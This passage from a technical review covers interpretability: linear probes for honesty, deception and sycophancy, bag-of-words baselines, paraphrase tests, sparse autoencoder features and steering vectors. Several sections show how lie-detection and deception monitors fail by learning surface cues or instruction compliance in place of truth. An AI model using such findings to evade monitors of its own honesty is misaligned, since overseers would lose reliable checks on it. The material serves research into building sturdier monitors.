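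The best probe for each model reached an AUC of at least 0.9997. Zolfaghari then tested the direction on 106 held-out questions reworded in three ways. AUC was 0.53 to 0.59 after word substitutions and after changes to sentence structure, and 0.52 to 0.58 after translation into another language and back. With so few questions, these scores are hard to distinguish from chance.

Fine-tuning produced the dishonesty here, so the result does not concern a model that knows the truth and conceals it. The probe may also have learned little about honesty. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two adapters on random data, and a probe could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. The direction that separated those adapters had little overlap with the honesty direction, but the control shows that a probe can easily distinguish two fine-tuned versions of a model even when their training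 data is unrelated to honesty.

The paraphrase result is also hard to interpret. The same probes worked almost perfectly on MMLU questions for four of the five models, and it would be odd for a direction to keep working when the subject changes but fail when a few words do. Zolfaghari warns that the adapters in the paraphrase experiment may have had different training settings from those in the main one. If so, the change of adapters could explain some or all of the drop. The small difference between light and heavy rewording fits that explanation. Testing the probes on the original questions with the paraphrase experiment's adapters would help settle this, as would retraining a probe on the paraphrases.

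### What words alone can predict

A high probe score means little if the words alone predict the label. The standard check is a bag-of-words baseline, a classifier that uses only a text's word counts, not word order or the model's activations. Common versions add short sequences of words or characters (n-grams) and use TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words found in most texts.

Garg calls the baseline's score the floor and compares it with the best possible score, the ceiling:

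share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

On most of the truth datasets that Marks and Tegmark used, the floor was near chance. On two datasets of statements about which number is larger or smaller, it was 0.99 and 0.97, so even a perfect probe could improve on it by only 0.01 and 0.03. Transfer to another topic was more informative. A baseline trained on the number statements had an accuracy of 0.49 on Spanish translations, while the published probes had 0.97. With a ceiling of 1, the probes recovered (0.97 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the headroom.

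Other published probes did less well in this comparison. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model were 94% to 98% accurate, but the floor was 92% to 98%. The conversations came from models told to play users with particular attributes, so the text often revealed the attributes. Sycophancy probes detect when a model is telling users what they want to hear. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that a word baseline came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of these probes on Gemma 3 12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama 3.1 8B.

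The score that word counts alone can reach depends on the property. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), they gave an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and attempts to bypass safeguards, which often involve distinctive vocabulary. For sentiment, they gave 0.83, compared with 0.97 for the activation-based method. Phrases such as "not bad" help explain this difference, because their meaning depends on how the words combine.

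When the floor is high, the test can't rule out that the probe uses the same words as the baseline, so the developer needs examples in which the usual cues point to the wrong answer. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, wrote 220 of these for probes that predict what a request requires: outside information, some calculation or processing, or an action that changes something. One request includes the fact that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, followed by a question about how many cables are in the report. The words "Current Stock" suggest a need to look up live data, but the request already contains the answer.

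| Test | Probes on four models | Text-only baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 920 ordinary requests | 92.5–94.8% | 83.3–86.0% |
| 220 requests with misleading cues | 58.2–62.3% | 35.9–38.6% |

These figures count a prediction as correct only if all three parts are right, which would happen 12.5% of the time by guessing. The probes beat the best baseline by only 7 to 9 points on ordinary requests but by about 20 to 24 on misleading ones, so the ordinary test understated how much the activations added. The probes' accuracy still fell by more than 30 points on the misleading requests, so they had probably learned some of the cues as well. On Llama 3.1 8B, 97% of predictions about actions were still correct, compared with only 73% for outside information and 67% for processing.

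### When truth coincides with something else in training

Probes can rely on cues broader than single words. For example, if the honest examples in the training data all follow the instructions and the dishonest ones all violate them, a probe for honesty may learn to detect compliance instead.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can therefore learn either one.

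With a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to play the game, that probe had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. It ranked the true values almost perfectly in reverse, as expected if it had learned the required answer. After training on conversations with both allies and rivals, the probe had an AUC of 1.000 on the same test, so the truth was still readable while the model lied. The mixed training set was about twice as large, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole gain. The game is also an easy case because the prompt states the secret value, and the probe may read a copy of it.

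Jayabahu also found a problem with any test that retrains probes. Across 14 versions of the game's instructions, probes retrained for each version on conversations with allies had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same activations, although both were perfect on allies. Someone who saw only the retrained scores might wrongly conclude that the new instructions had changed how the model represents truth. Haller and colleagues tested each probe on the same kind of text it was trained on, which makes this error less likely, but scores from a frozen probe on the same texts would still have been useful.

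Larger lie-detection studies show the same weakness. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered either as a normal assistant or as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. At first, each response came after the instructions that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the flat-earther instructions. The researchers then put both the true and the false answers after the same character's instructions.

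They also built three tests in which truth conflicted with another cue. In the first, earlier examples made the false answer more likely. In the second, the character privately believed the false answer. In the third, only the false answer followed the formatting instruction. For example, one prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

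| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Same instructions | Truth against formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest answers | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe from the study | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

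Like some earlier probes, the new one learned from plain and negated statements, but it also learned from questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer and the true answer was unlikely. Its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data to remove that cue. The result with characters is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. Other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three conflict tests but had an AUC of only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same instructions.

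The wording of the instructions used in training may affect a probe's performance more than most choices developers usually tune. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes with different honest and dishonest instructions, facts, layers and token selections. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. Not all of the 70.6% is due to wording, since some instructions also described different kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. But a developer who tries many layers with a single pair of instructions would probably gain more by varying the instructions.

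### A procedure for building a probe

Suppose a developer wants a probe that detects requests for the name of Mira Tolland's employer. The steps for training it also apply to probes that detect harmful requests and probes that check whether a model treats an implanted fact as true.

1. **Vary the wording within each class.** Write the examples in several families of phrasing, such as unfinished statements, direct questions, indirect questions, passives and translations. Use every family for both classes. If all the requests are questions and all the other texts are statements, the probe can succeed by detecting questions.

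2. **Balance the cue words across classes.** "Mira Tolland works for" requests the employer, but "Mira Tolland works for hours at a time on" does not. "Which company's badge does Mira Tolland wear to the office?" requests it without using "works for". Do the same for other likely cues, including length, format and any instructions that come before the text.

3. **Train a bag-of-words baseline on the same examples.** If it does much better than chance on held-out examples, inspect the words with the largest weights and balance those too. For some properties, such as toxicity, this may be impossible without making the examples unnatural. In that case, build a separate test set with misleading cues and compare the probe with the baseline there.

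4. **Keep related examples together.** Put all rewordings of one item in either the training set or the test set. Zolfaghari initially got inflated scores because nearly identical activations appeared on both sides of the split, and fixed this by keeping duplicates together.

5. **Hold out whole families of phrasing.** Train on statements and direct questions, for example, and test on indirect questions and translations. Then repeat with other families held out. A random split would put every family in the training set, so it couldn't show how the probe handles a new one.

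6. **Retrain on the held-out family.** If only the frozen probe fails, add more varied examples to the training data. If both fail, try other layers and check that people can still understand the reworded text before concluding that the model has lost the information.

As with the triplet test, the developer should report results separately for each kind of rewording. AUC measures only the order of the scores, so it is not enough for a probe that will trigger an action. A probe could have an AUC of 1 in both English and French but give all the French prompts lower scores than the English ones. A threshold chosen on English prompts would then miss most of the French requests. To catch this, the developer should fix the threshold on the training families and count misses and false alarms on the held-out ones.

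## Checking whether sparse autoencoder features respond to meaning

To train a probe, a developer chooses a property in advance and labels examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions, called features, from unlabelled activations. The developer then searches for a feature that matches the target property, such as one that is active on deceptive answers or on step-by-step reasoning. The search usually compares texts that have the property with texts that lack it. Like a probe, the feature it finds can respond to a word that the texts with the property share, and the way SAEs learn makes this more likely.

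### Training an SAE

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each active feature's value by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original vector:

features = ReLU(encoder weights × activation + encoder bias)

reconstruction = decoder weights × features + decoder bias

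ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts both parts to minimise a loss over many millions of tokens:

loss = squared distance between activation and reconstruction + λ × sum of the feature activations

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Top-K designs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest feature activations.

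This loss favours any feature that efficiently reduces reconstruction error across the data, whether or not the feature responds to meaning, and common words offer many chances to do so. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found that many short sequences of tokens occur over a million times as often as an arbitrary one. They also found that the last three tokens were usually enough to approximate an activation in GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model. They estimated that in one public SAE for that model, 35% to 45% of the features reconstructed common single tokens and almost 70% reconstructed common pairs. At one layer, a minority of features did not respond to any of 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features seemed to have more interesting meanings.

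### Why sparsity favours a recurring cue

Word frequency is only part of the explanation. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show mathematically that the sparsity penalty can favour a recurring word even when the SAE has all the directions it needs. In their model, an activation on reasoning text has two parts:

activation = a × cue direction + b × varied component

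The cue is something that recurs across reasoning texts, such as the word "wait". The varied component represents the many ways to word and arrange the same reasoning. It is random, with an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over k − 1 directions at right angles to the cue and to each other.

Because the directions are perpendicular, the SAE can set each feature separately. The value that minimises the loss is the activation's coordinate along that direction, moved toward zero by λ/2. Any coordinate smaller than λ/2 becomes zero. The cue has a single coordinate of size a, so it loses only λ/2 however large k is. The varied component's coordinates have a typical size of b/√(k − 1), which shrinks as k grows. Dividing the threshold by this typical size gives

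u = λ√(k − 1) ÷ (2b)

The theorem bounds the share of the varied component's squared length that the features recover on average:

recovered share ≤ √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) ÷ u

Suppose λ/b = 0.5. The last column below comes from an exact formula in the proof, which the final step simplifies into the bound.

| Directions in the varied component | u | Coordinates set to zero | Bound on recovered share | Exact recovered share |
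|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 68% | 48% | 15% |
| 144 | 3 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.04% |

If the cue is as large as the whole varied component (a = b), its coefficient falls by only a quarter in both rows.

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for Top-K designs. With K active features and k directions, the recovered share is at most K/(k − 1) × (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2). For 144 directions, this limit is about 9% with one active feature and 93% with ten, so the bound is weak unless K is very small compared with k.

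The theorem assumes a fixed penalty and a perfect set of perpendicular directions. Real SAEs usually have many more features than the activation has dimensions, so training could give a common combination of directions its own feature. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the varied component averages to zero, so the cue is the only thing all reasoning texts share. If they also shared a direction for the reasoning itself, then by the same calculation the SAE would keep it as easily as the cue. Some meanings seem to have such a direction, since probes trained on plain and negated statements found one for truth. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE can lose a meaning that has no stable direction, but only experiments can show which meanings lack one.

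### Testing candidate features for reasoning

Ma and colleagues used 22 configurations to test features that might represent reasoning. The configurations differed in model, layer, dataset or method of ranking features. The 14 main ones used two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The researchers chose middle-to-late layers, where features depended less on a few tokens, although studies disagree about which layers carry meaning best.

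They began with contrastive selection. They compared reasoning text, from either a set of hard maths problems or a set of general questions, with ordinary web text. For each feature, they took its highest activation in each 64-token passage and computed Cohen's d:

d = (average on reasoning text − average on web text) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The 100 features with the highest d became candidates. In the main configurations, their average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

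The researchers then tested each candidate feature with token injection. They found the tokens and short sequences on which the feature had the highest average activation, then added a few of them to web text. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start or inserting two pairs at random positions. If a feature represents reasoning, a few added tokens should have little effect on it. The researchers counted a feature as at least weakly token-driven if any method produced a statistically significant increase in its activation with a d of 0.2 or more.

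By this standard, injection triggered 45% to 90% of the candidates in the main configurations and 43% to 96% across all 22 configurations. But a d of 0.2 is a small effect. With a cutoff of 0.8, injection triggered 23% to 66% in the main configurations and only 1% to 8% in two older Gemma 2 models. Dependence on single words therefore varies a good deal across models and their SAEs.

In one Gemma 3 configuration, injection raised the mean activation of the candidate features from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 68, compared with 144 on reasoning text. The near match in the means probably reflects a few very active features.

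The researchers then used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to test the features that injection had not triggered. Gemini was given a feature's top tokens and most active passages, proposed what pattern the feature detected, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and it succeeded if the activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage, and it succeeded if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts at each kind per round, and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind.

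None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations passed, nor did any tested in the other eight configurations. One feature was active on a subtraction problem about stickers with each step narrated in the first person, but inactive on a version without the narration. It was also active on an account of someone who "first comprehensively filtered the water supply" for a colony. The feature seems to detect a style of writing common in models' reasoning.

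### How much the failures prove

The injection results are good evidence that contrastive selection often finds cue detectors. This is partly because maths solutions differ from web text in topic, notation and style as well as reasoning. If the candidates represented reasoning in general, the method should have selected many of the same features with both reasoning datasets, but in the Gemma 3 models only 11 to 32 of the top 100 were the same.

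The counterexamples are harder to interpret, because an adaptive search for a handful of failures shows that they exist but not how often they would occur in ordinary use. The same search might find failures in most detectors of any kind. Running it on a probe already known to generalise would show how demanding the test is.

Some paraphrases also appear to have removed the reasoning. One paraphrase for the same first-person feature turned a writer's deliberation about recent progress in AI into a plain statement that generative AI is advancing rapidly. A feature that tracks deliberation should be inactive on that statement.

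Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. A feature may respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, and a model may spread information about reasoning across many features or represent it nonlinearly. If all of a developer's candidate features fail, the developer can therefore still train a probe on many features together or on the activations.

### Trait features that survived paraphrasing

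Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) got a more favourable result for personality traits in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*. They searched the same DeepSeek-trained Llama model for features that represent the "Big Five" traits, using 500 pairs of sentences for each trait. Both sentences in a pair began with the same situation, such as comforting someone after a break-up, but one ended with the reaction of a person high in the trait and the other with the reaction of a person low in it. Sharing the situation removes the difference in topic that complicates the reasoning study.

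A feature became a candidate if it was active in at least 20% of the 500 sentences on one side, and in at least 80 more sentences on that side than on the other. For each trait, the researchers then chose one candidate that also changed the model's answers when they added its direction to the activations. They had a language model reword every pair and counted again, and all five features still passed. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026), a later paper, reports the original counts, which show how much each feature changed.

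| Trait | Original: high / low | Gap | Paraphrased: high / low | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202 / 45 | 157 | 224 / 64 | 160 |
| Conscientiousness | 347 / 31 | 316 | 349 / 20 | 329 |
| Extraversion | 429 / 110 | 319 | 446 / 148 | 298 |
| Neuroticism | 322 / 48 | 274 | 252 / 101 | 151 |
| Openness | 234 / 102 | 132 | 208 / 113 | 95 |

Three of the gaps hardly changed, but the gap for neuroticism fell by 45% and the gap for openness by 28%. A pass at a threshold of 80 does not show these losses. The openness feature is also a poor detector, since it was active in only 42% of the reworded high-openness sentences and 23% of the low-openness ones.

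This test is much less strict than the one for reasoning features. It has no lexical distractors, such as a sentence in which someone mocks compassion, and the paraphrases tend to replace one trait word with another. In one example, "warm, empathetic support" becomes "gentle, understanding encouragement". The tokens that most activated the agreeableness feature in the original sentences already included "gently", "empathy" and "encouragement". A feature that responds only to words associated with kindness, and not to what the sentence says about the person, would therefore pass.

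The conscientiousness feature is more convincing, even though about 86% of its top activations fell on full stops. The low-conscientiousness sentences also end in full stops, and the feature was active in only 31 of them. It may respond to a summary of the sentence that the model has gathered at the final token. Adding full stops to unrelated text would probably not activate it. A better test would use the words of the high-conscientiousness sentences to describe a careless person.

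### When a feature detects the content but no longer affects the answer

Zhang, Wang and Su describe a feature that was active in 88% of high-conscientiousness sentences and 10% of low-conscientiousness ones. Yet adding its direction at various strengths hardly changed the model's answers. Of 723 candidate features that three psychologists reviewed, only 138 changed the answers in a way that fit the trait.

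*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows that a feature's influence on the answer can also depend on wording. It proposes five stages for studying a feature: state the hypothesis in advance, extract features, test whether they affect the output, repeat the tests on altered text, and measure errors in the intended use. Munigety tried this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Carol and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Carol". An SAE trained on 2,000 prompts of this form had features that activated when a particular name was the answer.

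To measure a feature's effect, Munigety removed its contribution and recorded how far the correct name's lead over the other name fell. This lead, normally about 3.7, is the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

| Prompts | Average fall in the lead |
|---|---|
| Original form | 0.89 |
| New places and objects | 0.79 |
| "After Carol and Tom arrived at the park, it was Tom who handed a book to" | 0.42 |

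Munigety calls the new places and objects synonyms, but they include replacements such as "airport" and "harbor", so this row mainly shows that the features don't respond to irrelevant details. Even in this row, the effects of some features grew while those of others shrank. The last row actually rewords the prompt, which halved the average effect. The effect of the "Mary" feature fell only from 0.92 to 0.74, while that of the "Sid" feature fell from 0.85 to 0.08. All ten features were still strongly active, and the model still solved the task with a lead of 3.22.

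An attention head central to the task kept almost all of its effect on the reworded prompts. The model therefore seems to have used the same method on them, while the SAE had divided that method into features that matched the original form. An SAE trained on more varied text might do better. Removing 15 name features at once left the model correct on 98% of prompts, so other parts of the activation carried enough information to answer. A developer who disables the most obvious features for some content can't assume the content is gone.

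### Checking a candidate before using it

A developer would do best to select candidate features on matched pairs, like those in the trait study, and keep only those also selected on a second, independently written dataset. Token injection is an easy next test because it needs no new labels. For a feature that seems to detect requests for Mira Tolland's employer, the developer would add "works for" and the feature's other top tokens to unrelated text. If the activation often crosses the intervention's threshold, the feature will cause spillover.

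Features that pass can go through the same held-out tests as a probe, with a trained probe as an extra baseline. People should check that any model-written rewordings keep the target content, since the reasoning study shows how easily a model can remove it. If the feature will be used to change the model's behaviour, researchers should also test its effect on the rewordings, because activity alone doesn't reveal a drop in effect like the one in GPT-2 small.

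### Changing what the SAE learns

If most candidates fail, a different training objective may produce better ones. Dooms and Wilhelm handle token identity separately, with a table that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary:

reconstruction = decoder weights × features + decoder bias + table vector for the current token

Each vector in the table starts as the activation the model computes for its token without context, and training then adjusts it. Because the table accounts for the token itself, the features can represent what the context adds.

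On GPT-2 small, these tokenized SAEs needed about 25% fewer active features than ordinary SAEs to reconstruct activations equally well, and they reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality 6 to 10 times faster. On Pythia-1.4B, a larger open model, the researchers replaced the activations with reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. With the table, the loss rose by 4.5% instead of 7.6% at one layer, 5.5% instead of 8.1% at another, and 12.1% instead of 15.5% at a third.

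The features also appeared less tied to words. In a blind rating of 20 features per SAE, from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average for Top-K SAEs rose from 1.7 to 3.0. The sample was small, and the ratings didn't measure how the features respond to paraphrases. The table covers only single tokens, so features can still specialise in phrases such as "I need to", which were common among the failed reasoning features.

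Another approach relies on meaning usually changing more slowly than words. Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAEs reconstruct every token but add a loss term that makes part of the feature list similar for neighbouring tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives one feature list to each chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. Its Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the chunk's average activation. Cross-Chunk uses that average to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk in the same document, with the model processing the two chunks separately. The subject of a passage usually helps to predict the next passage, while its exact words often help little. Joint-Chunk combines the reconstruction and prediction objectives.

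Wang and colleagues trained all three on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, along with a temporal SAE and an ordinary token-level one. Each had 65,536 features and was trained on the same billion tokens. A language model then judged 1,000 random features from each SAE, using the passages that activated each feature most. It judged that 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features represented a stable concept that no simple surface pattern explained, compared with 17.2% for the ordinary SAE and 16.8% for the temporal one.

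A search test measured how often each SAE could pick out, from 749 candidates, a passage from the same document as a given passage when the two shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct passage in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE.

In a test of reasoning features similar to the one Ma and colleagues used, the researchers chose a feature for each of five relations, such as backtracking, where someone abandons a plan and tries another. They fixed a threshold for each feature, then rewrote passages in two ways. One version kept the relation but removed cue words such as "wait", and the other kept the cue words but removed the relation. When the cue words were removed, Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66% of backtracking passages, while the ordinary and temporal SAEs detected under 5%.

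A combined score averages the detection rate on passages without cue words and the rejection rate on passages that contain only cue words. A feature that was never active would score 50%. The ordinary SAE scored 46.6%, the temporal SAE 25.9%, and three versions of Joint-Chunk between 59.2% and 64.0%. The temporal SAE had the highest detection rate on the original passages, so testing only those would have favored the SAE whose features depended most on cue words.

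These gains are promising but come from a single model, and unlike Gemini's counterexamples, the rewritten passages were not adapted to each feature. Cross-Chunk's objective also rewards information that neighbouring passages share, which is mostly their topic. That suits a monitor for a broad subject but gives little reason to expect separate features for "Mira Tolland sued Halden Optics" and "Halden Optics sued Mira Tolland". Averaging over a chunk may blur such differences further.

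## Isolating the part that carries meaning and steering with it

An ordinary SAE's training doesn't distinguish a change of wording from a change of meaning, but a developer can supply that distinction with several wordings of the same content. Researchers have separated the two by averaging over phrasings, by reading activations through the attention heads that copy meanings, and by working in layers where different languages share a representation. The result is useful for steering only if it also works on wordings that weren't used to build it.

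### Averaging over phrasings

Suppose a developer writes the same content in m ways and records the model's activation for each at one layer. Each activation has two parts:

activation for phrasing i = content + wording term i

The average over all m phrasings is then

average activation = content + (wording term 1 + … + wording term m) ÷ m

Assume that the wording terms are independent, average to zero over all possible phrasings, and each have variance σ². Their sum has variance mσ², and dividing a quantity by m divides its variance by m²:

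variance of the averaged wording term = mσ² ÷ m² = σ² ÷ m

The typical size of the wording term is the square root of its variance, so averaging over 4 phrasings halves that size and averaging over 16 cuts it to a quarter.

Phrasings from one person or one model are rarely independent. If every pair of wording terms has correlation ρ, the variance becomes

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ m)

With a correlation of 0.2, 4 phrasings reduce the variance to 40% of its original value and 16 reduce it to 25%, but no number of phrasings gets it below 20%. A few phrasings that differ in grammar, vocabulary and language therefore help more than many near-copies.

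A cue that occurs in every phrasing doesn't shrink at all. If each wording term is the same cue plus an independent remainder, then

average activation = content + cue + averaged remainder

If every phrasing contains "works for", the average will contain the model's response to those words at full strength.

Building a steering vector by subtracting one set of prompts' average activation from another's can remove a wording cue, because anything that adds the same amount to both averages cancels. For a vector that represents a request for Mira Tolland's employer, the developer can write both prompts in each contrasting pair in the same form.

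| Requests the employer | Requests something else |
|---|---|
| "Who employs Mira Tolland?" | "Who admires Mira Tolland?" |
| "Name the company that Mira Tolland works for" | "Name the town that Mira Tolland lives in" |
| "Mira Tolland travaille pour" | "Mira Tolland habite à" |

Her name, the form of the prompt and the language are the same on both sides of each row, so they mostly cancel. They don't cancel completely because a model's response to a word depends on the words around it. The verbs don't cancel, but they change from row to row, so averaging reduces their effect.

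*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* tested averaging on DeepSeek-V3. For each English sentence, the researchers averaged the representations of its translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. This average leaves out the English sentence and its English paraphrase, so it can't simply contain their wording. The researchers then removed the part of the sentence's activation that lies along the average:

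new activation = activation − (activation · average ÷ |average|²) × average

They did the same to the paraphrase, and the two became much less similar, mainly in the central layers. Removing the average for an unrelated sentence had a smaller effect, so the average over translations had captured something specific to the sentence's meaning.

The researchers also averaged the activations of sentences that share a sequence of parts of speech. Removing these grammar averages made sentences with matching grammar less similar. Removing the meaning average barely changed how similar sentences with matching grammar were, but removing the grammar average had a stronger effect on how similar paraphrases were. A developer who subtracts the wording from an activation may therefore remove some of the meaning too.

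The averages for unrelated sentences probably had some effect because any average of sentences includes what all text has in common. Subtracting the average over a large set of unrelated texts first should reduce this effect. A further check in the same study suggests that more translations would probably not have helped. That fits the formula, since averaging over more translations doesn't shrink what they all share.

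However, translations usually share names, numbers and topic as well as their exact meaning, and the study had no lexical distractors to show whether the averages capture anything finer. It also measured similarity between representations, not whether the averages can change what a model writes.

### Heads that copy meanings and heads that copy tokens

Averaging requires several phrasings of each piece of content, but attention heads make it possible to extract meaning from a single activation. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head reads from its own selection of earlier tokens. Researchers had already identified induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found other heads that copy whole words.

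They used activation patching to find them. Each prompt contained a series of random tokens followed by a multi-token word or name, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt then repeated the series and stopped after "w", so a model could complete the word by copying it from the first half. In a corrupted version, the researchers replaced the first half with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy.

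They then took one head's output from the intact prompt, at the position just before the second "w", and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted prompt. If this made "ax" more likely, the head had contributed information about a token two steps ahead, which suggests that it carried the whole word. They scored each head by its average effect over 1,024 names and other subjects from CounterFact. To find heads that copy single tokens, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

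In four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the two scores mostly picked out different heads, called concept induction heads and token induction heads. Concept heads tend to read from the last token of a word, where earlier research suggests that models gather the word's meaning. Token heads tend to read from the token they are about to copy.

To see what each kind of head contributes, Feucht and colleagues replaced its output with its average output on unrelated text. Without its concept heads, Llama-2-7b became worse at giving translations, synonyms and antonyms for a list of words, but it could still copy random tokens. It could no longer copy random tokens without its token heads, but it could still translate. Removing either kind of head left it able to copy ordinary English words. The results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear, and the separation was weaker for single-token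 words.

With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have copied exactly. For example, it changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension. Llama-2-7b's paraphrase also left out "not without pleasure", so the remaining heads had conveyed the gist of the sentence but not every detail.

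Concept heads can also be used to steer a model. The researchers recorded the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated a word such as "child" from Spanish to Italian. When they inserted these outputs while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese, it tended to produce the Chinese word for "child", so the intervention changed the concept but not the output language.

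Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, turned these heads into a reusable tool. Each head has a value matrix, which extracts information from the activation it reads, and an output matrix, which writes the result back to the running sum. The researchers multiplied the two matrices for each of the 80 strongest concept heads and added up the products:

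concept lens = sum over concept heads of (output matrix × value matrix)

Multiplying an activation by the concept lens keeps mainly the information that these heads would copy. The lens was tested on word analogies. For example, "Athens" − "Greece" + "China", computed from the transformed activations, counted as correct if the nearest candidate word was "Beijing". On Llama-2-7b, accuracy rose from 47% with the original activations to 80% with the lens. For capital cities, this matched the model's own accuracy with five examples in the prompt. A token lens, which uses the token heads instead, worked better for changes of word form, such as "code" to "coding". Keeping only the 256 strongest of the lens's 4,096 directions did not reduce accuracy.

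The gain suggests that the original activations contained the relevant meaning but mixed it with spelling and grammar. A developer could apply a concept lens before measuring distances or training a probe, but the evidence so far comes from single words in one model from 2023. A lens that keeps the meanings of words may lose the relation between those words. For example, it may not distinguish "Mira Tolland sued Halden Optics" from "Halden Optics sued Mira Tolland", which contain the same concepts. The developer can check for this by applying the lens to all three texts before running the triplet test.

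### A space shared across languages and data types

The "child" experiment worked because the model could express a Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed a general explanation for this kind of transfer. In this hypothesis, a model's middle layers map different languages, code, images and sound into one space, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together. Its last layers would then convert the result into the required form. The name comes from a theory that a region of the human brain combines information from different senses.

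The shared space of a model trained mostly on English text also lies close to English words. The researchers showed this with the logit lens, which applies a model's final prediction step to an intermediate layer. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word from about layer 17 until layer 31. A model trained mainly on Chinese showed the reverse pattern with English text.

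To control for shared words, one of their tests compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with formal notation that states who sold what to whom. They then swapped the two names in the notation, which changes the meaning but keeps the same words. The correct notation was closer to the sentence than the swapped version, although for one older model, BLOOM, the result was not much better than chance. Such models therefore represent some information about who does what, even though embedding models often fail to distinguish captions that differ in this way.

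Wu and colleagues also tested whether the shared space affects what models produce. While Llama 3 continued Spanish and Chinese texts, they added the difference between its activations for "Good" and "Bad". This changed the sentiment of the text about as well as the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words did. Other experiments used English words to change the model's response to different kinds of data.

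| Input | English words behind the intervention | Intended result | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums such as 4 = 1 + 3 | Number words | The model writes 2 in place of 3, then adds 1 to correct the sum | Over 90% |
| Python calls of the form range(end) | "start" and "end" | The model writes range(0, end) | 67% |
| Images with two colours | Colour words | The model names a new colour for one part and the original colour for the other | Over 80% |

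The arithmetic result is especially good evidence that the vector did more than make "2" more likely, because that alone would not explain why the model then added 1. The success rates are the best among several strengths or layers, so a developer who fixes these settings in advance will probably get lower rates.

These results suggest that a vector built from English examples can work in other languages, but they don't show that English examples are enough. Because the shared space lies closest to English, it may represent distinctions less clearly when English doesn't make them. Including translations in the average is safer, as long as the developer also tests the vector in languages that weren't included.

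### Testing steering on new wording

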